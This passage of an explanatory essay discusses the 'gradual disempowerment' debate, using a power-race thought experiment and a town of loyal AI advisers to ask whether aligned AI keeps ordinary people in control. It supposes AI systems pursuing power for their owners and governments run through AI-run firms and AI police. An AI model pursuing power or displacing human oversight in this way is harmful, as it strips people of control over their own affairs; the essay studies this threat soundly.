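*Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* adds that companies may benefit more from AI representatives than individuals do. A company's systems can share information and work towards one goal, while each citizen's system serves that citizen's own goals. This advantage comes partly from law. Shareholders also want different things, but company law lets them act through a single organisation. Citizens can act together through unions, parties and town councils, which could have AI representatives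 too.

A participant who sided with the paper proposed a contest between two teams of people and AI, in which only the more powerful team survives each week. One team tells its AI to gain as much power as possible. The other adds that its people must stay in charge, so it loses. Greenblatt objected that with aligned AI, this requirement puts a team at almost no disadvantage. The AI can pursue power just as hard and let its people decide later what to do with it, so their team would win nearly half the time.

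Greenblatt accepted that keeping human control sets a team back more if alignment remains unsolved. Suppose either of two teams may start up to three months ahead, with every lead equally likely, and the careful team spends a month on safety. It then has a one in three chance of finishing first, because it must have started more than a month ahead. If the safety work succeeds half the time, the careful team finishes first and keeps control one time in six. Greenblatt still regarded this as a single loss, while the paper's defenders expect human control to cause new losses every week.

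### A town full of loyal advisers

To separate these disagreements, suppose everyone in the dye makers' town has an adviser that never lies, knows whatever anyone could find out, and wants exactly what its owner wants. The town has 10,000 residents, one dye works and a council.

The advisers are best at reducing ignorance. They find out why the fish are dying, notice that the draft rule defines waste as solid matter, and explain what a different rule would do. The owner of the works no longer has to choose between speed and control, because her AI does what she would have told it to do at a meeting. This removes the drift in Critch's story. People may still choose to remain ignorant of some things, and an adviser that insisted on making them wiser would no longer simply be doing what they want. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who joined the 2025 discussion, pointed out that an AI that follows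 people's wishes may also respect their wish not to question what they believe.

People who know about a problem can't always solve it by bargaining. Suppose the filter costs £1 million a year and a clean river is worth £150 a year to each of 10,000 residents. If everyone gives £100, they can pay for the filter and each gain £50. But a resident who gives nothing keeps her £100 and reduces the fund by only a ten-thousandth. If residents care only about their own gain, each one's loyal adviser will therefore tell her not to pay.

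The advisers could draft a contract that takes effect only if everybody signs, which would have been too tedious for 10,000 people to negotiate themselves. But any resident could then refuse to sign without a discount, and a loyal adviser would point this out. A compulsory charge of £100 avoids this problem, and every adviser would recommend voting for it. Advisers to the ten firms in the layoff model would likewise tell them to keep automating too much until a tax applied to all ten. Advisers can make such rules easier to design and cheating easier to detect, but somebody still has to enforce the rules. Nobody can do that between states, so Duvenaud's doubts about the diplomats remain.

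Advisers are least useful to people who have already lost their power. Suppose the residents know what is killing the fish and have agreed on the charge, but the government gets its money from AI-run firms, uses AI police and has stopped holding elections. The residents' advisers can explain the situation accurately and still have no good plan to offer. The owner also has a loyal adviser, which may be telling her how to keep things as they are, so equally good advice doesn't make the residents as powerful as she is.

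They could have done much more ten years earlier, when the town still had elections and the works still needed staff. A warning then could have led residents to demand shares, constitutional rights or a limit on automated policing. The strength of Greenblatt's case depends on whether people get such warnings early and act on them before the harm is obvious.

Even if he is right that people will keep control, most people may not share in it. He wrote that the typical person shouldn't find his argument reassuring, because it shows only that some humans could stay in charge and cheaply keep the others alive. In the town, the owner and her adviser could run the works as she wished while the other residents lived on the taxes she paid and had no say over the river.
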